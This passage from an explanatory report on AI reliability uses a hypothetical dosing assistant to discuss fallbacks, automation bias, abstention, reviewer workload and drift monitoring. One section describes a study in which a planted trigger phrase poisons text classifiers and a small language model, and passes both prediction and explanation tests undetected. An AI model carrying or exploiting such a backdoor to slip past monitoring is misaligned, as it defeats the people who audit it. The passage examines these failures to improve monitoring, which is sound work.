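| Three-layer contracts | A minimum probability that all three layers hold | The measured probabilities still apply | Each layer needs its own evidence and adds delay |
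| Structural abstention | Fixed code computes each value from a confirmed question | The templates and data are right, and users read what they confirm | The system declines everything outside its templates |
| Isolate-then-aggregate | A stated number of altered passages can't change the winning answer | One error doesn't spread to several passages | Each passage needs a model run, and answers spread across passages may be lost |

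The dosing assistant could use structural abstention for routine questions, followed by a dose guard. Voting makes sense only when several independently written documents answer the question.

This combination can still fail if the formulary misprints the standard dose as 800 mg instead of 400 mg. For a patient with normal kidneys, the code returns 800 mg and the 400 mg guard blocks it. But for a patient whose kidney test reads 25, the code halves the misprinted dose to 400 mg, which passes the guard even though the right dose is 200 mg. A separate 200 mg maximum for patients with low kidney function would stop the overdose, provided that the kidney result is right and the hospital didn't copy the maximum from the same formulary.

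## Falling back to simpler methods and to people

A guard that blocks an 800 mg dose prevents an overdose, but the patient still needs the drug. The fallback takes over when information is already poor, and it may depend on that same information. As before, all figures for the dosing assistant are illustrative.

### Choosing a fallback

After the assistant abstains or a guard blocks its answer, the builders have six choices.

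| Fallback | When it is safe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the missing fact | The user can find it in time | The nurse weighs the patient |
| Try an independent source | The second source didn't get its facts from the first | Software checks the pharmacy's list of withdrawals |
| Give a narrower answer | The answer doesn't rest on the doubtful evidence, and nobody could mistake it for the full one | The assistant says that the drug needs a recent kidney test, but gives no dose |
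| Show the evidence without a conclusion | The reader has the time and knowledge to judge it | A pharmacist sees two conflicting protocols with their review dates |
| Refer to a person | Someone is free and can get better information | The on-call pharmacist phones the ward |
| Stop | Doing nothing harms the patient less than acting on a guess | The assistant withholds a drug that can wait until morning |

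The choice of fallback should depend on what went wrong. Take the 40 kg patient whose record says 80 kg. The assistant proposes 400 mg, twice the right dose, and then abstains because the weight looks odd for the patient's height. A simple dose calculator that takes over and reads the same record also proposes 400 mg, and so does a pharmacist who works out the dose by hand from that record. Their agreement adds no information about the weight, but it may persuade the nurse that the dose is right. A simpler method using the same source helps only when the source is correct and the main system misread it.

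Searching again has a similar limit. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, an assistant for skin diseases that can repeat its search. A language model assesses whether the retrieved documents are sufficient. If it finds them insufficient, it identifies what is missing, rewrites the query and tries again, up to three rounds in all. CORA rated the documents sufficient for 45.5 percent of 4,855 multiple-choice questions and 43.8 percent of 998 questions based on recent case reports, so more than half would have needed another fallback. A false protocol can also end the search in the first round, because it appears to answer the question.

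A system can use several fallbacks at the same time. If the kidney test is too old and the patient has a severe infection, the assistant can ask for a new test and refer the case to a pharmacist immediately, so that someone can decide on a first dose before the result arrives.

### Reduced service when images are poor

A system can also keep working, but more cautiously. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps its full function despite a fault, often by switching to a backup that the fault doesn't affect. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced function. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues built a fail-degraded pedestrian detector for automated cars (*Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, 2026).

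Their monitor measures 12 properties of each camera image, including brightness, contrast, sharpness, noise and the share of pixels that are too dark. A small neural network has learned which combinations of these properties are typical of the detector's training images. It gives each new image x a score L(x), which is low when the image's properties are unusual.

The detector attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each possible pedestrian and reports those above a threshold. Most detectors keep this threshold fixed. Here it depends on the image:

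threshold = ½ + ½ tanh(0.15 (L(x) − 33)), with a maximum of 0.7

The threshold falls from 0.7 when L is 43 to 0.5 when L is 33 and 0.05 when L is 23, so in a very poor image the detector reports even faint signs of a person. Kees and colleagues assume that missing a pedestrian is worse than detecting one who isn't there. They add that another sensor can check a false detection, while a missed pedestrian goes unnoticed.

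They tested two detectors with a fixed threshold of 0.7 and with the adjustable one. Recall is the share of pedestrians the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The figures are averages per image.

| Detector | Recall, fixed | Recall, adjusted | Precision, fixed | Precision, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 42.8% | 47.4% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| DETR | 60.5% | 62.7% | 36.6% | 34.9% |

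With YOLO, recall rose on 377 images and precision fell on 25. This is a good tradeoff if missed pedestrians matter most, but the adjusted detector still misses more than half of them on average. The results also don't show that the monitor is necessary, because a lower fixed threshold for all images might have worked about as well. The formula lowers the threshold for every image with L below about 35.8, and the median for the training images is roughly 33, so it treats more than half of ordinary images as somewhat degraded.

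The monitor responded to all six kinds of damage that the researchers added to images, such as blur, darkness and simulated dirt on the lens. When they replaced the 12 properties with features from a standard image-recognition network, it couldn't reliably detect any of the six. They suggest that such features describe what an image shows but don't reflect small changes in its quality. A hospital should likewise measure the condition of its documents directly, for example by counting illegible characters, missing pages and empty fields, rather than rely on a model that compares meanings to detect these problems.

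Copying the threshold rule would be dangerous, because a lower threshold would make the assistant give more doses on worse evidence. The assistant should instead copy the rule's shift towards the less harmful error. When a record is poor, it should require more confidence before giving a dose but less before warning of a possible allergy. For example, it might normally warn when the estimated chance of an allergy is above 20 percent, but lower that threshold to 5 percent when half the record is missing.

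The shift needs a limit. Kees and colleagues point out that with a completely corrupted image, their detector would always report a pedestrian and the car would never move. An assistant that warned about every drug would be just as useless. The method also would not help with a withdrawn protocol that is clean, complete and easy to read, because it reacts only to inputs in poor condition.

### Air France 447

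Eventually a system may have to hand control to people. On 1 June 2009, the automation on an Air France Airbus A330 handed control to its pilots at 35,000 feet, on a flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The official account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators.

At 02:10:05 UTC, the speed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The reading on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the air data, as its designers intended, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against leaving the flight envelope.

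This abstention was reasonable because the computers no longer had a reliable airspeed. But the two copilots in the cockpit didn't know how fast the aircraft was flying either. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the speeds on the standby instrument and the right-hand display fell a few moments later, so the extra displays gave the crew no independent reading.

The copilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed. The left-hand reading was correct again after 29 seconds, but by then the aircraft had slowed by about 50 knots. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously, which meant the wings were close to losing lift. The copilot kept making nose-up inputs, and the aircraft stalled at about 38,000 feet.

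The captain returned from his rest about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. At around that time, all the recorded speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which is how a pilot begins to recover from a stall, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the first wrong reading, and everyone on board died.

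BEA attributes the accident to a sequence of events in which the airspeed readings became inconsistent, the copilot's inputs destabilized the flight path, and the crew didn't connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. They then failed to recognize the approaching stall and, later, the stall itself. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, so having trained people available was not enough.

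For the dosing assistant, "Unable to answer" would be a poor handover, because the nurse might open the record, see 80 kg and calculate the same wrong dose. A better message would be "The recorded weight has doubled since last week. Weigh the patient before calculating a dose." The nurse would then know which fact is doubtful and how to replace it.

An alarm in a knowledge-based system can fall silent in the same way as the stall warning. Suppose software raises an alarm when too many search results come from protocols that are over a year old. If a fault removes the review dates from the store and the software counts only dates it can read, its count of old protocols falls to zero and the alarm stops. The software should treat a missing date as a failed check.

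### Whether people catch wrong advice

After a handover, the user at least knows that something is wrong. When the checks miss a false protocol, the nurse sees an ordinary answer, and the hospital relies on her to notice the error. Most controlled studies of this problem involve doctors making diagnoses, which is similar to checking a dose but not the same.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning,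 compared with 84.9 percent for the group with correct suggestions, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

Experience reduces people's tendency to follow wrong suggestions but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, and that of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. A dosing assistant that is nearly always right would build the same kind of trust.

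Hospitals often expect citations to help people check an answer. Chanda and colleagues studied this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

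Citations that seemed supportive helped physicians correct wrong answers but also led them to give up right ones. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted CORA's answer in 76.9 percent of cases when a citation seemed supportive and 34 percent when none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when a citation seemed supportive, compared with 23 of 25 when none did.

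Those last figures come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random. The physicians also judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, the result is worrying for the dosing assistant. In that study, a passage cited for a wrong answer could only appear to support it, and a careful reader might have noticed the gap. But a withdrawn protocol does support the old dose, so a nurse who follows the citation will find the same dose that her screen shows.

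Other studies found more resistance. Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* kept their own correct answer in 85.6 percent of cases when the AI was wrong. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 10 percent of the time, so they avoided its errors largely by ignoring it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* was a small pilot study, mostly of nurses. Participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

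How often people agree with wrong advice can also overstate its influence, because they make some of the same mistakes without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured this by generating AI suggestions and hiding them from some of the doctors. Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, doctors still gave a matching diagnosis in 19 of 47, though the difference could be due to chance.

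Together, these studies are good evidence that people miss many errors in AI advice. They give no reliable figure for how many wrong doses a nurse would catch, so the builders would have to measure that by planting errors on their own screens.

### What warnings and abstentions change

Warning people about doubtful answers can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions on six cases, three with planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

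The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. Each case's rating was the average from three language models of different families. Using three models can expose one model's mistake, but if all three are given the same false protocol, they could give the nurse a green light for the wrong dose.

Hiding doubtful advice altogether seems even safer. Simulations of this approach, called abstention, usually assume that people then decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician treated simulated patients who had acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem that can have up to three causes at once. The AI gave a score for each cause, and the clinician decided whether to treat it.

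Each participant treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either all of the AI's scores or only the correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers the decisions for which the AI's score was wrong or withheld, and the matching decisions made without AI.

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | AI abstained |
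|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention brought unneeded treatment back almost to its level without AI, but did not reduce missed treatment. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 11 more when the AI abstained than when they worked alone. Each clinician in the abstention group had confirmed in advance that when the AI abstained, its prediction could have been either that the patient had the condition or that they did not. Some may still have taken an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, or given more weight to the causes for which they saw a score.

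The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the increase. On the other hand, the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, and only about 11 percent of the hidden scores were correct. A real system would hide more good advice and show more bad advice. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests experience may help. The experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians, so the difference may have another cause.

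This affects the threshold for answering, which under Chow's rule falls as the cost of abstaining rises. A hospital that counts only the phone call as that cost will set the threshold too high, and the assistant will abstain too often. The cost should also include any harm from abstentions that make staff less likely to give a needed drug. The wording of the message matters too, because staff could read "No dose recommended" to mean that the patient doesn't need the drug. "The patient may still need this drug, but the kidney test is too old to set a dose" makes that mistake less likely.

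### When everyone needs help at once

Even good reviewers can check only so many cases. Suppose the assistant now serves a group of hospitals and receives 2,000 questions a day, and a pharmacist needs six minutes for each referral. The daily workload is

staff hours = questions × share referred × 6 / 60

If the assistant refers 5 percent of questions to the pharmacists, they receive 100 referrals, which take 10 staff hours. If the protocol store fails and the share rises to 40 percent, they receive 800 referrals, which take 80 hours. That requires ten pharmacists working eight-hour shifts on a day when the hospitals planned for one or two.

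When staff are short, queues grow quickly. At six minutes per referral, one pharmacist on duty around the clock can handle 10 an hour, more than enough for the usual four or so. During the outage, about 33 arrive every hour if questions come in evenly. After three hours, 70 are waiting, and a nurse who joins the queue will wait seven hours. If the store recovers at that point, the pharmacist needs another 12 hours to clear the backlog. Six minutes is also optimistic, because the pharmacist may have lost access to the same protocols. At 12 minutes per referral, the outage would need 160 staff hours a day.

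A stricter confidence threshold makes this worse. At a cut-off of 0.80, the system left 30 percent of the calibration questions unanswered, and staff would need 60 hours to answer that share of the questions on a normal day. The hospitals therefore have to choose the error limit and the number of reviewers together.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, ran into this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that going ahead is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and had the cars pull over and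 park.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes; Waymo's account gives no number. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve a car manually, and stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had already reported that in February about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at a time worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The ratio on the night of the power cut may have been different.

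Asking for confirmation was a cautious rule for one car at one broken light, but it failed when thousands of lights went dark together, because every request had the same cause. Stopping wasn't safe either, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can block an ambulance. Waymo said it had introduced the checks early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its larger scale. Its remedy is to send the cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Each car then has an independent source to consult before asking a person, but the cars will also cross more junctions without anyone checking.

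According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, some of the stuck robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have had to free particular cars first. Treating each car as a separate case would make that difficult.

The hospitals could use this kind of connection to save pharmacists time. Suppose the 700 extra referrals during the outage concern only 50 protocols. If pharmacists spend half an hour confirming each protocol from a paper copy or with the specialist who wrote it, the assistant can then answer the questions that depend on it. The work takes 35 hours, including 10 for the ordinary referrals, instead of 80. But each confirmation now affects 14 answers on average, so if a pharmacist confirms an outdated copy, the mistake reaches about 14 patients instead of one. A second pharmacist should check each confirmation against a different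 copy.

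## Predicting that the system will leave its envelope

If the protocol store fails without warning, 70 referrals can be waiting for one pharmacist within three hours. With a day's notice, the hospitals could call in more staff and print the protocols that nurses use most. Staff may want to predict three things: whether a planned use falls inside the envelope, whether the error rate has already risen unnoticed, and whether it will rise later. Each prediction needs different evidence. As before, all figures for the dosing assistant are illustrative.

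### Judging a planned use

Suppose the hospital wants nurses on a new dialysis ward to use the assistant. Testing it there would take hundreds of cases, and a pharmacist would have to check every answer. The builders would first like to use tests they have already run to predict whether the ward's questions fall inside the envelope.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "validity envelope" for the conditions under which people can predict that a system's results will be valid, which may mean correct, safe or fair. Formally, it is the largest set of cases in which the expected validity is at least ω and the prediction error is at most σ. The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that each succeed 62.5 percent of the time. The owner of a car that fails mainly on winding roads can avoid those roads, but the owner of one that fails in no simple pattern can't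 tell which journeys are safe.

An assessor is a model that predicts whether another system will succeed. Builders train it on past test results, each pairing a description of the case with a label for whether the answer was right. *IntroLM* (2026) writes the assessor's estimate as P(ℓ = 1 | x), where x is the question and ℓ is 1 if the answer is good enough and 0 if it isn't. Unlike the checks on evidence and answers that run on each question, an assessor of this kind needs neither passages nor an answer, so builders can apply it to questions that nurses haven't asked yet.

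*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an assessor that predicted whether GPT-3 models would succeed at converting data into standard formats. Rejecting every case with a predicted chance of success below 1 percent avoided 46 percent of the failures and lost only 1.5 percent of the correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the models would have got 552 right and 448 wrong, and the assessor would have rejected about 206 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones. Of the 786 answers left, 242 (31 percent) would still be wrong. Rejecting the cases most likely to fail is useful for saving money, but this error rate is far too high for drug doses.

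Stricter accuracy targets are much harder to meet. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) paired 41 language models with 12 simple assessors each and trained the assessors on the models' exam results. Most of the 492 pairs did little better than chance, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The paper also measured the share of questions each pair could accept while keeping accuracy above a target. The best pairs did well at 80 percent accuracy, but the share they could accept fell drastically at 90 percent and was close to zero above 95 percent. A hospital that tolerates errors on only 2 percent of questions needs 98 percent accuracy, a level at which these pairs could accept almost no questions.

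Those assessors worked from the wording of a question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), since published in *Nature*, instead rates each question's demands, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge. An assessor then uses the ratings to predict whether a model will succeed. Across 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1, the assessor averaged an AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, respectively.

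An individual model can also differ sharply from a pattern that holds on average. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) predicted how well models would solve maths problems in a language they had not yet been tested in. Its predictions were off by 3.2 percentage points for a language's average difficulty and by about 6 for a particular model. But Apertus-70B scored 23 percent in English, when its size and the features of the language implied 75 percent.

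Suppose an assessor predicts that the assistant will answer 98 percent of 400 past dialysis questions correctly. If this is 4 points too high, the error rate will be 6 percent, three times what the hospital expected. The assistant's own record is also a poor source of training data for the assessor, because at a 2 percent error rate, 1,000 labelled answers include only 20 failures. A low prediction is therefore a good reason to keep the assistant off the ward. If the prediction is high, the tests are worth paying for and still necessary.

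### Estimating the error rate without labels

Once the assistant is in use, its error rate can rise while nobody is checking the answers. Garg and colleagues proposed a way to estimate accuracy without new labels in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Their method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled cases from the original conditions.
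2. Find the confidence threshold that puts the same share of those cases below it.
3. In the new conditions, use the share of cases below that threshold as the estimated error rate.

When the assistant answered all 1,000 calibration cases, it got 90 wrong. Suppose 90 of the cases had a confidence score below 0.55. If 150 of the next 1,000 questions score below 0.55, the method estimates an error rate of 15 percent on those 1,000 questions.

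Some answers below the threshold can be right. Of the 90 such answers in the calibration set, 40 might be wrong and 50 right, while another 50 wrong answers score above 0.55. The estimate is still correct because the 50 right answers below the threshold offset the 50 wrong ones above it. After a shift, the method works only if these two groups remain about equal in size.

The estimate becomes too low if a protocol is withdrawn and nobody updates the store. Suppose the pharmacy changes a dose and 50 answers with high scores are now wrong. The true error rate rises to 14 percent, but the estimate stays at 9 percent because the scores don't change. Poor scans can make the estimate too high. If they push 60 right answers below the threshold, the estimate rises to 15 percent although the assistant makes no more errors than before.

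In experiments on several kinds of shift, Garg and colleagues' estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without assumptions about how the data have changed. The hospital can treat a rise in estimated error as a reason to look more closely, but an unchanged estimate is weak evidence of safety.

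### Auditing a sample of answers

To detect errors that don't affect the confidence score, somebody has to check answers. Suppose 2 percent of the assistant's answers are normally wrong, and the hospital wants to know if the rate rises to 5 percent. Pharmacists check 50 randomly chosen answers a day, which takes five staff hours at six minutes per answer.

A sequential test keeps one running total of the evidence and limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. Running a separate test every day, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, would give a 97 percent chance of at least one false alarm over a year if the tests were independent (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵).

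The simplest version multiplies likelihood ratios. A wrong answer is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 times as likely if the error rate is 5 percent as if it is 2 percent. A right answer is 0.95/0.98 = 0.969 times as likely. The product starts at 1, and after each audit, software multiplies it by 2.5 if the answer was wrong or 0.969 if it was right. The alarm sounds when the product reaches 100. If the error rate stays at 2 percent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 100, however long the audits continue.

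If the rate has risen to 5 percent, the logarithm of the total grows on average by

0.05 ln 2.5 + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.98) ≈ 0.0163

per audit. Reaching ln 100, or 4.605, therefore takes about 4.605 / 0.0163 ≈ 283 audits, or nearly six days. The exact average is closer to 300, because the last wrong answer usually carries the total past 100 instead of landing on it.

If the assistant gives 1,000 answers a day, about 180 more patients than usual will get a wrong dose during those six days. Auditing 200 answers a day would cut the time to an alarm to about a day and a half, but it would take the pharmacists 20 hours a day.

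The calculation also assumes that the rate is already 5 percent when the audits begin. After 1,000 audits at the normal rate, the logarithm of the total has fallen to about −12. If the rate then rises to 5 percent, the total takes about 1,030 audits, or three weeks, to reach 100. The usual remedy is to reset the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Detection then takes about 240 audits on average, even if the total is at 1 when the rate rises, but the hospital has to accept a false alarm about once every 10,000 audits, or 200 days.

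A smaller rise may go unnoticed. About 29 right answers cancel the effect of one wrong answer, so the total tends to grow only if the error rate is above roughly 3.3 percent. If the rate rises from 2 to 3 percent, the original test will probably never raise an alarm. A hospital that wants to detect such a rise needs a test designed for it and more audits.

*WATCH* (Prinster and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general sequential monitor. It works like a gambler who keeps betting that new cases differ from earlier ones. The gambler can't expect to gain if nothing has changed, so large winnings are evidence of a change. The monitor weights the cases to adapt to a mild change in the mix of inputs, such as more elderly patients, without raising an alarm. It is also designed to distinguish a change in the right answers from inputs far outside the earlier range. This would help the assistant's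 builders choose a remedy, such as more tests for a new kind of patient or new documents for a changed dose.

None of these calculations allows for mistakes by the auditors. If a pharmacist checks a dose against the same withdrawn protocol that the assistant used, the audit records a wrong answer as right. The pharmacists need a separate source, such as the list of withdrawals. They also have to choose answers at random, because checking only those that nurses question would miss the errors that nurses accept.

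### A competence envelope with four axes

An audit can detect a rise only after some patients have received wrong doses. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, claim to have a monitor that anticipates errors years ahead without labels. They start from a "competence envelope", the set of operating conditions in which both a model's predictions and its explanations are reliable. The conditions vary along four axes of stress:

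- Drift: new inputs differ from those the builders trained the model on.
- Scarcity: the builders have too few good training examples.
- Contamination: some of the data are false, through error or attack.
- Resource degradation: the system has less memory, computing power or sensor data than planned.

A model has to pass two tests to be inside the envelope. For each case, it produces a set of plausible labels, and the prediction test requires at least 88 percent of these sets to contain the right label. The explanation test uses a profile φ that records how strongly the model relies on each feature of the input. It compares this with a reference profile φ₀ by calculating

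S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀)

S is 0 if the two profiles give the features the same relative weights, and the test requires it to be no more than 0.20.

The main experiments used small text classifiers. One predicted which of 30,066 Telegram messages about the war in Ukraine people would forward widely, and the other which of 36,642 Reddit posts about climate would be popular. With a Telegram model trained on 2,400 messages from January, the share of sets that contained the right label fell from 93 percent in January to 82 percent in May. When the researchers cut the training set from 4,000 messages to 300, S rose from 0.13 to 0.33, but the January sets still passed the prediction test. They conclude that each test catches failures the other misses.

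The tests are independent partly because of how S is calculated. For each training set size, S is the same every month because it depends on the trained model, which doesn't change after January. S calculated this way can't be used to detect drift in a fixed model's inputs. The prediction test can, but it needs labels. That test first fails the 88 percent limit in March, when the model's error rate has already risen from 16.5 to 28.3 percent.

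Two further experiments cover the remaining axes. When the researchers removed the smallest 70 percent of a model's weights, as one might to run it on a weaker computer, S rose to 0.26 while the prediction test still passed. In a simulated attack, they added a rare phrase to widely forwarded training messages, so the model learned to associate it with popularity. Adding the phrase to unpopular messages then misled the model 88 percent of the time, up from 28 percent before the attack. Its accuracy on similarly altered test messages rose from 73 to 89 percent, so the model seemed to be improving.

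S increased with the strength of the attack, but only from 0.10 to 0.18. This was below the limit of 0.20, so even the most heavily poisoned model would have passed both tests. In a similar attack on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, neither test revealed the planted phrase, although the success rate of the strongest attacks reached 100 percent. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method. They had calculated the explanations from clean texts, which never contained the phrase.

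### What the separation theorem proves

The paper's central result is a theorem about why tests of predictions can miss such faults. Take two models that give an input x the scores s(x) and

s′(x) = s(x) + W·v(x)

where v is a feature that equals 0 in every case available for testing, and W is a large number. In testing, the second term is always 0, so the models give identical predictions. Accuracy, calibration and every other measure based on those predictions must also be identical. If v later becomes 1 for some cases, the second model adds W to their scores and can get them wrong. In a numerical check with W = 8, both models were 82 percent accurate in testing, but when the researchers activated the feature, the second fell to 41 percent.

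For the dosing assistant, the hidden feature might be a ward code. Suppose one version of the assistant doubles the dose for any patient whose record contains code 90, which the hospital has never used. Tests on past records can't distinguish this version from a sound one. If the hospital then gives code 90 to a new dialysis ward, every patient there gets twice the right dose.

The proof relies on this deliberately built dependence. Shakhovska and colleagues present it as an example to show that such a pair can exist, and they don't claim that deployed models typically contain one. A second theorem covers features that are almost always 0 in testing. When they checked it, predictions stayed nearly the same while the explanation profiles remained clearly different.

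The theorem also covers only evidence that testers gather before the shift. After the dialysis ward opens, wrong doses for its patients can turn up in the pharmacists' random audits, and the likelihood-ratio test can detect the rise in errors without anyone examining the model's weights.

Even before the shift, the theorem doesn't rule out every test based on outputs. It assumes that testers draw cases from ordinary data, but they can also invent cases. If they add code 90 to an old record and the dose doubles, they have found the fault from the outputs alone. In the paper's example, changing v from 0 to 1 and comparing the scores reveals W. It is hard to know which of many thousands of features to change, and access to the model's weights can help. The paper's conclusion that testers must have such access is therefore stronger than its proof supports.

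Explanation tests also need a sound reference model, and they examine only the model under test. If the pharmacy withdraws a protocol and nobody updates the store, the assistant's weights don't change, so an explanation profile taken from them doesn't change either.

### Whether the monitor forecasts errors

Shakhovska and colleagues report in their introduction that the monitor had a rank correlation of 0.90 with later errors and cut errors by 28 percent. Rank correlation measures how closely two quantities put cases in the same order, and a value of 1 means the orders are identical. The table gives the monitor's average reading and the model's error rate in each period. The first column covers the period the model trained on.

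| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 2019–2023: reading | 0.241 | 0.255 | 0.263 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| Reddit: errors | 15.3% | 28.6% | 31.8% | 33.9% | 34.5% |
| Telegram, January–May 2026: reading | 0.212 | 0.232 | 0.247 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Telegram: errors | 13.4% | 24.0% | 27.5% | 30.9% | 34.6% |

The correlation was 0.90 for the five Reddit periods and 0.60 for Telegram. If the readings were unrelated to the errors, five periods in random order would give a correlation of at least 0.90 about 4 percent of the time and at least 0.60 about 18 percent of the time.

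Each of the monitor's readings uses posts from the same period as the error rate beside it, so the result is evidence about estimating current errors without labels, not about predicting later ones. The paper claims to anticipate errors "up to six years ahead", but these readings span only four years after 2019.

Pairing each reading with the next period's error rate is a fairer test of forecasting. It gives a rank correlation of 1.0 for Reddit and 0.8 for Telegram, each from only four pairs. But errors rose in every period of both datasets, so the calendar date alone has a perfect rank correlation with them. Showing that the monitor adds anything beyond the date would require data in which errors sometimes fall.

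The readings are also a poor guide to the size of the problem. The supplement labels them as the average of 1 minus the model's confidence, which is the error rate implied by that confidence. On Reddit, this implied rate rose by less than 3 percentage points while the actual error rate rose by 19. Elsewhere the paper describes the monitor as a weighted combination of this measure, input drift and explanation stability, so it isn't clear what the other two contributed. Input drift on Telegram peaked in March and then fell, while errors continued to rise.

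The later rise in the error rate may be overstated. In the first period, the share of prediction sets containing the right label should have been close to the 90 percent target, but it reached 95 percent with the larger training sets. This could happen if some test messages were also in the training set, which would make the first period's error rate too low.

The 28 percent reduction matches the Reddit result when the model declines half of its inputs. The error rate among its answers then falls from 32.4 to 23.4 percent. When the model declines 30 percent of its inputs, the error rate falls to 26.9 percent, a reduction of 17 percent. The monitor helps choose which inputs to decline, but almost a quarter of the answers are still wrong even when the model declines half of its inputs.

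Neither experiment involved a system that retrieves documents or a task like drug dosing. For now, the hospital can predict some exits better from its own records. If the pharmacy last reviewed 300 of the assistant's 920 usable protocols in one week of March, all 300 will pass the 12-month limit the following March unless someone reviews them first. Staff can also list planned changes, such as a new ward, a formulary revision or a model update, and schedule tests before each one.

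### The sepsis alert and COVID-19

In 2020, an unscheduled change took an alert system at the University of Michigan's hospital outside its envelope. The system, made by the medical software company Epic, warned staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COVID-19 changed the mix of patients, and because many now had a fever from a virus, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis changed too. The hospital switched the system off that spring because of spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes the case.

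Both the inputs and their meaning had changed. A drift monitor might have detected the unusual number of fevers, but staff couldn't have used it to tell whether the alerts were wrong. They could have found that out by checking a sample of alerts. A forecast based only on the hospital's earlier records would have had no COVID-19 cases to learn from, although staff who followed the news had some warning that the patient mix would change.

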